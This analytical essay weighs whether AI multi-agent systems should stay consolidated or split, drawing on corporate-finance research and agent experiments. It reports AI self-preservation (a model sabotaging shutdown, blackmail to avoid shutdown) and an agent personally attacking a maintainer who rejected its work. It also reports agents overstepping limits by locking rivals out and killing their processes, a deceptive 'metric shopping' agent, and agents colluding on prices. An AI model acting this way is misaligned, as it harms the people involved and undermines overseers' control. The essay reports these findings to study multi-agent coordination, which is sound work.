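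Some agents have also resisted removal, which is the closest equivalent to a manager's fear of cuts. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people who it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic (2026) recounts a case outside testing, in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an AI agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. These cases show that an agent doesn't need a salary or a career to try to overturn a decision, but not how often agents would lobby a coordinator in ordinary work.

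Agents can also hold private information without trying to hide it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A coordinator could therefore make bad decisions even if none of its agents had a reason to mislead it.

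A coordinator may also believe false reports. Anthropic gave an agent four sources of information, one of which gave false information at a set rate, and didn't warn it that any source might be unreliable. The sources overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the unreliable one by comparing them. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, another line of Claude, fell to 62%. This shows that some coordinators would be easy to mislead if agents misreported to get more compute. It doesn't show that agents would misreport, because the researchers scripted the false information.

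### Identical agents with incompatible tasks

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 is the most direct test of whether copies share aims. In each run, Anthropic told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

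With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised some of their own work as a rival's. Each agent was trying to complete its assigned task and the others were in the way, so the conflict didn't require any dislike of work.

Anthropic classed a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

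The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and Anthropic counted these runs as truces. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. Still, Mythos 5 differed enough from the older models to suggest that developers can reduce this kind of conflict.

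In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents made a truce by agreeing to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust agent won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set. A division manager lobbies in much the same way when proposing to judge projects by whichever measure suits the division.

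The experiment shows that using the same model doesn't give agents a common goal or authority. These agents had contradictory instructions, the power to lock one another out and no coordinator to settle the dispute. Without a common goal or authority, they were never one consolidated system in the sense used here, so the experiment doesn't show that agents in a well-run system would fight.

Agents can also waste a shared resource without hostility. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. This resembles the case of two middling divisions, in which each manager seeks leverage only because the other does. But a manager has limited time to lobby, while an agent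 can repeat a request with almost no effort.

### What a split would leave

Splitting a company removes the central budget that its divisions lobby for, and there is some evidence that companies invest differently without it. Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* followed 165 conglomerates from 1979. By 1994, 55 of them had sold their unrelated divisions to focus on one core business, and their investment had become more like that of specialists. Another 57 had been taken over or liquidated, so the evidence on refocusing comes only from firms that survived.

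Independent companies still have conflicting interests. They put pressure on suppliers and customers, argue over contracts and sometimes go to court. The independent parts of an AI system would have to settle their differences in similar ways, and running them on the same model might not help. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each did best by betraying the others, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. When it made them competing sellers, they cooperated on prices instead of competing. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching public listings. A system that split up so that its parts could trade with one another might therefore not get competitive prices.

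Splitting is more likely to end a conflict over something the parts can divide. If each agent had a fixed share of the job queue, none would gain by flooding it, although some capacity would sit idle. The three agents rewriting one program couldn't divide it, because only one version could run on the server. If they were independent, nobody could order two of them to stop. A coordinator with authority over all three could have prevented the conflict by choosing a language before they started.

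## Do narrower organisations work better, and do narrower AI agents?

Even a company with an honest headquarters and no lobbying might work better after a split, because people who run one business may run it better than people who run six. Economists give three main reasons. Managers have limited attention, the people closest to the work know things they can't easily pass upward, and managers have more reason to improve a business if their rewards depend on it alone.

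Many recent AI experiments compare a single agent with a team that divides the work. They mostly test whether dividing labour helps, but labour can be divided without a split. A company can divide it between departments, and an AI system can divide it between agents that all answer to one coordinator. Few of the experiments address whether the parts do better when nobody can overrule them.

### Attention and incentives

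*Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos, 2021) models how managers spend their limited attention. In the model, managers in complex environments allocate attention in ways that turn small differences in expertise into large differences in what the firm does. A chief executive who runs a toy business and a cereal business, and knows slightly more about toys, might watch the toy market closely, learn still more about it and neglect the cereal business. The model is about managers in general rather than conglomerates, but it would help explain why spin-offs of unrelated businesses showed the largest gains.

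The incentive argument for spin-offs is that managers gain more from improving their own division. Suppose a division makes up 10% of a company's value and its manager owns shares in the company. If the manager raises the division's value by 20%, the shares rise by only 2%. If the manager instead held shares in the division as a separate company, the same improvement would raise them by 20%. But a company can get some of this effect without a spin-off by paying bonuses on a division's profits. Hoang and colleagues also surveyed finance chiefs, few of whom thought independence would make division managers work harder.

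Neither argument transfers well to AI. A company can't copy its chief executive, but an operator can run a second copy of a coordinator and give it half the agents to supervise. The two copies then have to coordinate with each other. Developers can also reward an agent for its results on one kind of work even if the agent doesn't control its own resources.

### What happens to existing factories when a firm diversifies

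In *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, Schoar (2002) used census records to compare the productivity of American factories. Conglomerates' factories were more productive than those of stand-alone firms. But when a firm diversified, its overall productivity fell, because the factories it already owned lost more productivity than the ones it bought gained.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a typical stand-alone factory scores 100 for productivity, and a strong firm has ten factories that score 110. The firm buys two more that score 90, which then rise to 95 while the original ten slip to 108. The average for all twelve falls from 106.7 to 105.8, still above the typical stand-alone factory's 100. A researcher who compared firms in a single year would conclude that diversified firms are more productive, while one who followed this firm over time would conclude that diversifying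 had hurt it.

Schoar describes the decline as a "new toy" effect, in which managers turn to the factories they have just bought and neglect the others. But Gomes and Livdan built a model that produces the same pattern without distracted managers. In it, firms diversify when their current business is weakening, so the old factories would have declined anyway.

Even if distraction explains the damage, a break-up might not reverse it. The new factories may stop taking up so much attention after a few years, and a split would then recover little. The improvement in investment that Feldman found after spin-offs was also temporary.

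An AI system can take on a new kind of work by starting more agents, without taking any away from the old work. Retraining more closely resembles diversification, since training a model on new tasks can weaken its older skills. The operator can prevent this loss by keeping the earlier version for the earlier tasks, and that version doesn't need to be independent.

### Knowledge that stays with the people who use it

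In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people in it. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery, and a shipper knows which vehicles will travel half empty. Much of this knowledge goes out of date quickly or is hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions. His subject was whole economies, but the argument also applies to a headquarters managing distant divisions.

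In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn records and skilled workers' habits into data that a company can copy, and because it lets a headquarters process far more data than people could. They therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

In their model, two local managers and a headquarters first decide who will own two assets, such as two cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Contracts can't specify this effort in advance, so the parties divide the proceeds afterwards. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it would add over every order in which the parties could join together. Owning a café matters because it gives a manager something to fall back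 on if the others don't cooperate.

Let $G$ be the value a manager's extra effort adds when all three parties work together, and $m$ the value it adds when the manager works only with headquarters and one café. Using both cafés together multiplies $m$ by $\lambda$, and working alone multiplies it by $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. The manager's reward for extra effort is then

$$\text{headquarters owns both: } \tfrac{1}{3}G + \tfrac{1}{6}\lambda m, \qquad \text{managers own one each: } \tfrac{1}{3}G + \tfrac{1}{6}m + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha m.$$

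The first is larger if $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. If a manager working alone could get 20% of the value, coordination would have to multiply the value by more than 1.6. (Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, if the effort of headquarters matters enough.)

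In Hayek's case, only the local manager can hold the knowledge that makes a café valuable. Headquarters may own both cafés, but the second is worth nothing to it without the second manager. Central ownership then brings no gain from coordination and takes away each manager's fallback, so the managers should own the cafés. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it along with the cafés, and the earlier condition applies again.

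Headquarters must also be able to use all this knowledge. If there are $N$ managers and headquarters can handle only $K$ of their assets, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With ten managers and $\alpha$ at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle five assets needs coordination to multiply value by about 2.5. If AI lets it handle all ten, the required multiple falls to about 1.2.

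The case for staying whole may be stronger than this for a consolidated AI system. In the model, local ownership helps only by giving managers a reason to put in effort, and an AI agent might work just as hard whoever controls its processors. On the other hand, the model compares local owners with a headquarters that makes reasonably good use of its information, and it leaves out lobbying and the chance that headquarters funds the wrong work.

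Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence largely from retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These cases show that local knowledge can move to the centre, though a shop's sales are unusually easy to record.

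They also describe when an economy run entirely by AI might stay decentralised. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so a rover there has to make its own decisions. Even machines can't write contracts that cover every situation, so an agent may need authority to act when something unexpected happens. Both are good reasons to let agents decide things locally, but neither requires the agents to be independent. A rover can steer itself around a rock while controllers on Earth still choose where it goes.

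### When agents fail to share what they know

Knowledge may not reach the agents that need it, even when it is easy to write down. This happened in Anthropic's experiment with groups of four agents that each had private facts. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, in which discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows. People either don't mention a fact that only they have, or stop pressing it once the others agree with each other.

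So it isn't enough for knowledge to be transferable, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume it is when they treat knowledge as something headquarters can own. The experiment still supports their conclusion more than Hayek's, because the remedy was to give one agent all the facts. Independent agents with different goals would have less reason to share what they know and might do worse.

Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a similar experiment at NTT Research. Each agent saw a small part of a hidden flag, and the group had to work out which country's flag it was. Accuracy rose as the groups grew from 4 agents to 16, then levelled off, and had fallen by 128. Larger groups had more information, but they tended to split into camps that supported different answers.

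The best result came from a group in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the manager and read reports from agents using the older, less capable GPT-4o. The same arrangement did much worse with GPT-4o as the manager. This is consistent with the idea that the benefit of central control depends on how much the centre can process. But the evidence comes from one artificial puzzle with a single right answer, and finding it was a goal shared by every agent.

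### When does a team of agents beat one agent?

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five ways of organising agents and six sets of test tasks. Prompts, tools and the computing allowed were the same throughout, so the agents in a team had to share the amount of computing that a single agent had to itself. Otherwise, a team might do better only because it used more computing.

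One of the five arrangements was a single agent, and the other four used several agents. In the first of these, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, they reported to a coordinator. In the third, they debated as equals, and in the fourth, they had a coordinator but also discussed some things directly with each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports the results for each set of tasks. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

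| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Team with a coordinator | Best result reported for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The average effect of using a team of agents was close to zero, but results varied widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A coordinator can then combine their findings.

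The Minecraft tasks consist of steps that depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because the recipe was instantly available and every agent could see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages and had less left for the task.

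How easily the work divides seems to matter more than how hard it is. A single agent succeeded about 35% of the time on both financial analysis and command-line tasks, but adding a coordinated team helped greatly with one and hurt the other. Kim and colleagues also rated the complexity of each set of tasks, and the financial and Minecraft tasks scored almost the same despite opposite results. Six sets of tasks are too few to settle the point, since they also differ in other ways, such as how many tools the agents had.

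The paper's best-known finding is that teams tend to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hinder if it succeeds more often. Kim and colleagues call this capability saturation, and consider the single agent's success rate the most reliable predictor of whether a team will help. When one agent already does well, a team has less to add, but coordinating it still uses resources.

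The 45% comes from a regression. If $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, then the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236P.$$

This reaches zero when $P$ is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is very uncertain because the estimate of 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other number held fixed, that range puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

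Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of validation cases, or 15 out of 16, from eight models on the software and command-line tasks. Each case used only 20 tasks, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points. The regression behind the 45% figure also included results from both sets of tasks, so the validation data wasn't entirely new.

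Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, identify further problems. The validation compared the single agent with whichever of the four types of team did best. Chance can also create the predicted pattern, because a lucky run by the single agent makes its success rate look high and the team's gain look small, even if the two are unrelated. The term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant after a correction for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. A single agent's success rate is still linked to the success of agents in general, but that is much less surprising.

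Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service in about 7,950 simulated conversations, following a preregistered plan. They used a team of three agents: one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. With no limit on computing, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

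This team had a serious flaw, however, because the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the tools it was asking the database agent to use. About three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment. Their result is good evidence that a badly informed coordinator can ruin a team, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

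Better models will probably make teams less useful for some work, but perhaps not for work that divides easily. Xin Liu, one of Kim's co-authors, told VentureBeat that coordination is still worthwhile on tasks like financial analysis even as models improve.

### Finding flaws and sharing code

Anthropic tried a larger team on work that divides easily. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. For comparison, other agents searched assigned sections of the code without communicating. With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and those that did not communicate found 21.

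The coordinating agents used 27 million tokens, though, and the separate agents used 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3. About half of the coordinating agents' 266 flaws were outside the main sections of code that the separate agents were told to search. Without those flaws, the rates are roughly 5 and 3 per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable.

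The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the others found. Some of the coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this specialisation to prevail in future, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of extra tokens and a wider search.

The experiment also doesn't compare central control with independence. The agents that worked alone had less freedom than the coordinating ones, because someone else chose where they searched. The coordinating agents could search wherever they expected to find the most flaws, so part of their advantage may have come from making decisions locally while sharing a goal and accepting an arbiter's verdict.

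Software development is harder to divide, because one agent's change can break another's work. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours proposing changes to a shared program. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that made it into the program fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them.

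Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, whose agents kept to their own files, got most of their changes accepted. Only Sonnet 5's agents got most of their changes accepted while often working on the same files as other agents. All the games were bad, so a high acceptance rate didn't mean the team had made something good.

Some teams' instructions also assigned roles such as programming and play-testing, and other teams had a chief executive that gave out tasks. Neither made much difference. Evidently the title alone doesn't make a coordinator much help, though the result is only weak evidence about coordinators that can control budgets and reject bad work.

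Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when working together, even in pairs. It is therefore better to divide an AI system's work where the parts seldom need to work on the same thing.

### Are specialists better than generalists?

Most agents in these experiments were specialists only because their instructions gave them a particular role. The same general model could have done any of the jobs. A company that moves an engineer to sales has to wait while that person learns to sell, but an AI system can reassign an agent almost immediately, so it gains less from making roles permanent.

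Specialist agents might be more useful if they run on different models. Shaw reports that in the flag experiment, teams of eight that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams that used only one of them. GPT-4o relied more on what it had seen, while GPT-5.4 considered other possible answers more.

Kim and colleagues found less benefit from mixing. In a small test on web research, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members. Among the exceptions, a weaker Anthropic model coordinating stronger ones scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of strong models. Strong workers generally seemed to matter more than a strong coordinator, the reverse of what happened with the flags.

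Neither experiment tested models trained for a single field. A model trained for chemistry might answer chemistry questions better than a general one, and an operator would then have good reason to use both. But the operator could keep both under one authority, as a hospital employs surgeons and radiologists without turning them into separate companies. A specialist would need independence only if control by the larger system made it worse at its job, for example by retraining it for other work.

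### Separate agents and independent agents

Kim and colleagues call agents "independent" when they work separately and have their answers joined together at the end. Across all the tasks, these agents succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. This is weak evidence against splitting, because the agents had no resources of their own and couldn't refuse a task or trade with one another. They also divided the work without talking, which independent companies rarely do.

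Agents from different developers come closer to real independence. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that agents working in the open world will need to communicate flexibly, because fixed rules for exchanging messages can't cover every situation. The parts of a divided AI system might eventually face the same difficulty, because even if they started with identical models and shared conventions, separate updates would gradually make them less alike.

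A direct test of independence would keep the division of labour the same and change only who has the final say. For example, two groups searching for security flaws could have the same agents, tools, targets and total number of tokens. In one group, a coordinator could reassign agents and move tokens between them. In the other, each agent would control its own tokens and could turn down requests from the rest. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

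## Would splitting stop one part's failure from sinking the rest?

Independence might keep a part going when another part fails, even if it doesn't make the part better at its work. The Swiss bank UBS had shown by 2008 that businesses within one company can both protect and endanger each other. Its investment bank could borrow cheaply because the safer private bank gave the whole company a high credit rating. When the investment bank made large losses, clients of the private bank withdrew their money.

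### When joining insures and when it spreads failure

When two businesses combine, the profits of one can cover the losses of the other, but a failing business can also bring down a healthy one. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the businesses owe, though economists long assumed that combining them makes bankruptcy less likely.

Suppose two units each have an 80% chance of earning 20 and a 20% chance of earning nothing, independently of each other. If they are separate companies with debts of 8 each, each has a 20% chance of default. If they are one company with debts of 16, either unit's 20 can pay the full debt, so the company defaults only if both earn nothing. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

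Now suppose each unit owes 12. Each still has a 20% chance of default on its own. A joint company would owe 24, which one unit's success can't cover, so it would survive only if both succeeded. Its chance of default is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

Joining is beneficial when debt is below 10 per unit, halfway between the high and low earnings, and harmful when it is above. Banal-Estañol, Ottaviani and Winton (2013), in *The Flip Side of Financial Synergies*, call the benefit coinsurance and the harm risk contamination. In their model, lenders ask for higher repayments if they expect to recover less after a default, which can push a joint company's debt above that threshold. Joining is therefore less attractive when default destroys more value or average returns are lower.

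The cost of a default matters as well as its probability. Banal-Estañol and colleagues assume that default destroys a fixed share of a business's earnings. If that share is 35% and each unit owes 12, joining the units costs each an average of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 20 = 1.12. If each owes 8, joining saves nothing by this measure, because the rescued unit has no earnings to lose. The rescue has value only if default would also destroy that unit's future business.

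*Financial Synergies and the Optimal Scope of the Firm* (Leland, 2007) models companies that choose how much to borrow and save tax by borrowing. Merging two typical companies raised their combined value by only 0.6%, probably less than the fees for arranging the merger. Separation was better when the businesses had very different risks, since a safe business can afford much more debt than a risky one. In one example, a company that separated a very safe quarter of its assets gained 13.6% of the value of the separated assets.

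About two thirds of that gain came from better use of debt, including tax savings that an AI system wouldn't get. The rest came from limited liability, which lets a company's owners avoid losses beyond the company's assets. Someone else bears those losses, so an AI system whose goals included that person's interests shouldn't count avoiding them as a gain.

### Selling a division when cash runs out

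A company with enough cash can survive a bad year without selling anything. Dai, Giroud and colleagues (2024), in *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, model a company with two divisions whose incomes fluctuate. It can keep cash in reserve at a small cost. If it needs more, it can issue shares, for a fixed fee of 1% of its capital plus 6% of the money it raises, or it can sell a division. (They call the sale a spin-off, although it brings in cash.)

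If the divisions differ only in size, the company never sells one while it still has cash. Once the cash runs out, it either issues shares or sells a division, whichever costs less. With the fees above, it issues shares. If the fixed fee is 2%, it sells a division that makes up less than 3% of its capital, and issues shares if neither division is that small. If it can't issue shares at all, it sells the smaller division.

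If one division is more productive or would fetch a better price, the company may sell before its cash runs out. It may even sell the more productive division, as in an example where that division is small and would fetch 70% of its full value, while the other would fetch only 10%. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that real companies that need cash tend to sell the divisions that are easiest to sell, even if those are the more productive ones.

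Corporate socialism, or favouritism towards weak divisions, makes a sale less costly because the favouritism ends when only one division remains. In the model, it wastes up to 2% of the company's capital each year, and the company may then sell a division even when it has plenty of cash. It also makes cash less valuable: for a company that has almost run out of cash and can't issue shares, an extra dollar is worth $4.60 more than its face value, compared with $22.50 more without corporate socialism. If managers can also lobby against the sale, the $4.60 rises to $20.50, and an inefficient company may stay together for longer.

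The advantage of sharing money inside a company should be greatest when outside money is hard to get. Matvos and Seru (2014) tested this in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, using a model fitted to American diversified companies from 1980 to 2006. They estimated that headquarters treated the weaker of two divisions as if it were 12% more productive than it was, and the stronger as if it were 9% less productive. With easy access to outside money, specialist companies would have had a large advantage.

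During the financial crisis of 2007–2010, diversified companies could still move money between divisions while specialists struggled to raise any. Matvos and Seru estimate that moving money internally offset 16% to 30% of the increase in financial stress at diversified companies. They simulated only the rise in the cost of outside funding, to separate its effect from those of falling demand and government rescues. The estimate therefore depends on their model, but the actual values of diversified companies also rose relative to those of specialists during the crisis. A split that benefits a company in normal years might therefore leave it worse off in a crisis.

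### From debts to promised work

For an AI system, the closest equivalent of debt is a commitment it has to meet, such as a deadline or a promised level of service. Spare compute and other reserves correspond to cash, and technical isolation corresponds to separate legal liability.

Suppose two parts each have 20 processors, and each set works on 80% of days. If each part has promised work that needs 8 processors, sharing helps in the same way as in the financial example, because one working set can do both jobs. If each has promised work that needs 12, one working set can't meet both commitments.

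A company in this position would default on all its debts, because its lenders have a claim on both units. An AI system could instead finish one part's work and use the remaining 8 processors for some of the other's, which is more than two separate parts could do. Sharing does harm only if the coordinator divides the processors badly, such as by giving each part 10 so that both miss their deadlines, or if one missed commitment counts against the whole system.

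Failure is more likely to spread between AI agents in other ways. An attacker who steals one agent's password may be able to use it to reach the others, and agents that share a memory may all act on the same false record. If one agent behaves badly, customers may lose trust in all of them, much as private-banking clients left UBS.

The case for selling a part is weaker for an AI system than for a company. An AI system short of compute can often save an agent's memory, shut the agent down and restart it later, whereas a company that closed a factory for six months would probably lose workers and customers. A system might still give up a part whose work couldn't wait, if somebody offered enough compute in return.

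The evidence from the financial crisis probably applies better to AI systems. If cloud providers have plenty of processors to rent, independent parts can manage without a shared pool. In a shortage, a coordinator could still move processors to the most urgent work, while a separate part might find none available. Before splitting, a system should therefore assess how its parts would manage in a shortage as well as under current conditions.

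### Does isolation need independence?

Companies can separate their debts without becoming independent. In a business group, a parent owns subsidiaries that are legally separate companies. If a subsidiary fails, the parent usually doesn't have to pay its debts but can choose to help. In Altieri and Nicodano's model, in *Bankruptcy, Value Puzzles and the Survivorship Bias*, a group is worth more than either a conglomerate or two independent companies, because one company can support another without being forced to fail with it.

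In their model, support goes in only one direction, but the same reasoning applies to the earlier example if each unit helps the other whenever it can afford to. With debts of 8, a successful unit has 12 left and can rescue the other. With debts of 12, it has only 8 left and lets the other fail.

| Arrangement | Chance that a unit defaults, debts of 8 | Chance that a unit defaults, debts of 12 |
|---|---|---|
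| Two independent companies | 20% | 20% |
| One company with joint debts | 4% | 36% |
| Group with separate debts and optional support | 4% | 20% |

A consolidated AI system could copy this arrangement by giving each part its own servers, passwords and memory and limiting how much compute any part can use, while still letting a coordinator send help. The parts wouldn't need the final say over their decisions. So protection against a local failure, such as a broken server or a stolen password, is a reason for internal barriers but seldom a reason to split.

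The argument for independence is stronger if the coordinator itself might fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) examines systems in which three agents answer the same question and a program takes a majority vote. It finds that adding agents can't make such a system more reliable than that program. Similarly, if a coordinator can remove the barriers between parts, those barriers give little protection against an attacker who controls it. An independent part could refuse the coordinator's orders, but an operator could get much of the same protection by denying the coordinator a few dangerous powers, such as deleting every part's backups.

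Altieri and Nicodano also point out that insurance can make diversified companies look worse than they are. Bankrupt companies drop out of research databases. If diversified companies survive bad years more often, more weak ones remain in the data and lower their average. In a simulation, this effect produced an apparent discount of 2.55% for conglomerates compared with independent companies, about a fifth of the 13% in early estimates. A comparison of whole and divided AI systems could have the same flaw if it left out failed systems.

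### Copies that fail together

Separation protects against failure only if the parts don't all fail at once. Let $p$ be the chance that a unit succeeds and $\rho$ the correlation between the two units' results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The chance that both fail is then

$$(1-p)\,[1 - p(1-\rho)].$$

The table applies this to the two units in the example.

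| Correlation | Both units earn nothing | One company defaults, debts of 8 per unit | One company defaults, debts of 12 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

As a separate company, each unit has a 20% chance of default whatever the correlation. As the correlation rises, joining the units provides less insurance and spreads less failure. At a correlation of 1, joining them makes no difference.

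Copies of an AI model can make very similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told agents in another experiment to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

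Agents that tend to make the same choices can also make the same mistakes. Some agents flooded a job queue and others all betrayed one another at the same moment, in both cases partly because they had settled on the same strategy. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and may run on different models, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

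Dividing a large group of copies might not make them behave differently. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of identical models playing a game in which pairs of agents scored points by choosing the same word. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So if a system split a large group in two, both halves could develop the same habit without any contact. The game involved only two words at a time, so it is weak evidence about more complicated decisions.

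Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In the example above, a correlation of 0.77 would raise the chance that both units fail from 4% to 16%. This is a rough illustration, because a forecast can be slightly wrong, while the units in the example either succeed or fail completely.

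*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they share a developer or a basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so better models may not solve the problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs from 48 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The programs often failed on the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

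Shared errors also limit the value of adding more agents. A formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) implies that $m$ agents whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ provide as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

agents with unrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than 2.

Even very different models can fail together if they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns that agents may share a faulty search index or monitoring system and so reason from the same false evidence. Two parts of a divided AI system would have this problem if they still bought their data from one supplier, even if their servers were completely separate.

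Most of this evidence comes from tests and simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes little evidence of such failures in systems people actually use, though it expects the risk to grow as these systems become more common. Independent parts might also grow less alike over time, but on the day of a split they could be identical, so an attacker who knew how to trick one could trick the other the same way.

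## Can splitting give an advantage over rivals?

A company might also split to change how its competitors behave. In one well-known model, a company earns more by dividing into units that compete with each other as well as with its rivals, even though the extra competition lowers the market price.

### How a company can gain by competing with itself

In the model, companies sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. The price then settles at whatever level sells the total, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition. Let the price be $a - Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and let each item cost $c$ to make. Choosing units so that $a - c = 1$ keeps the figures simple. A seller that produces $q$ while the others produce $R$ earns

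$$q(1 - q - R),$$

which is highest when $q = (1-R)/2$. With $n$ identical sellers, $R = (n-1)q$, so each produces $1/(n+1)$. The price exceeds the cost by the same amount, and each seller earns $1/(n+1)^2$.

Two companies therefore earn 1/9 each, or 0.111. Suppose one splits into two units whose managers each care only about their own unit's profit, while the owner collects both profits. The market now has three sellers, each earning 1/16.

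| Who has split | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| First only | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both | 0.080 | 0.080 |

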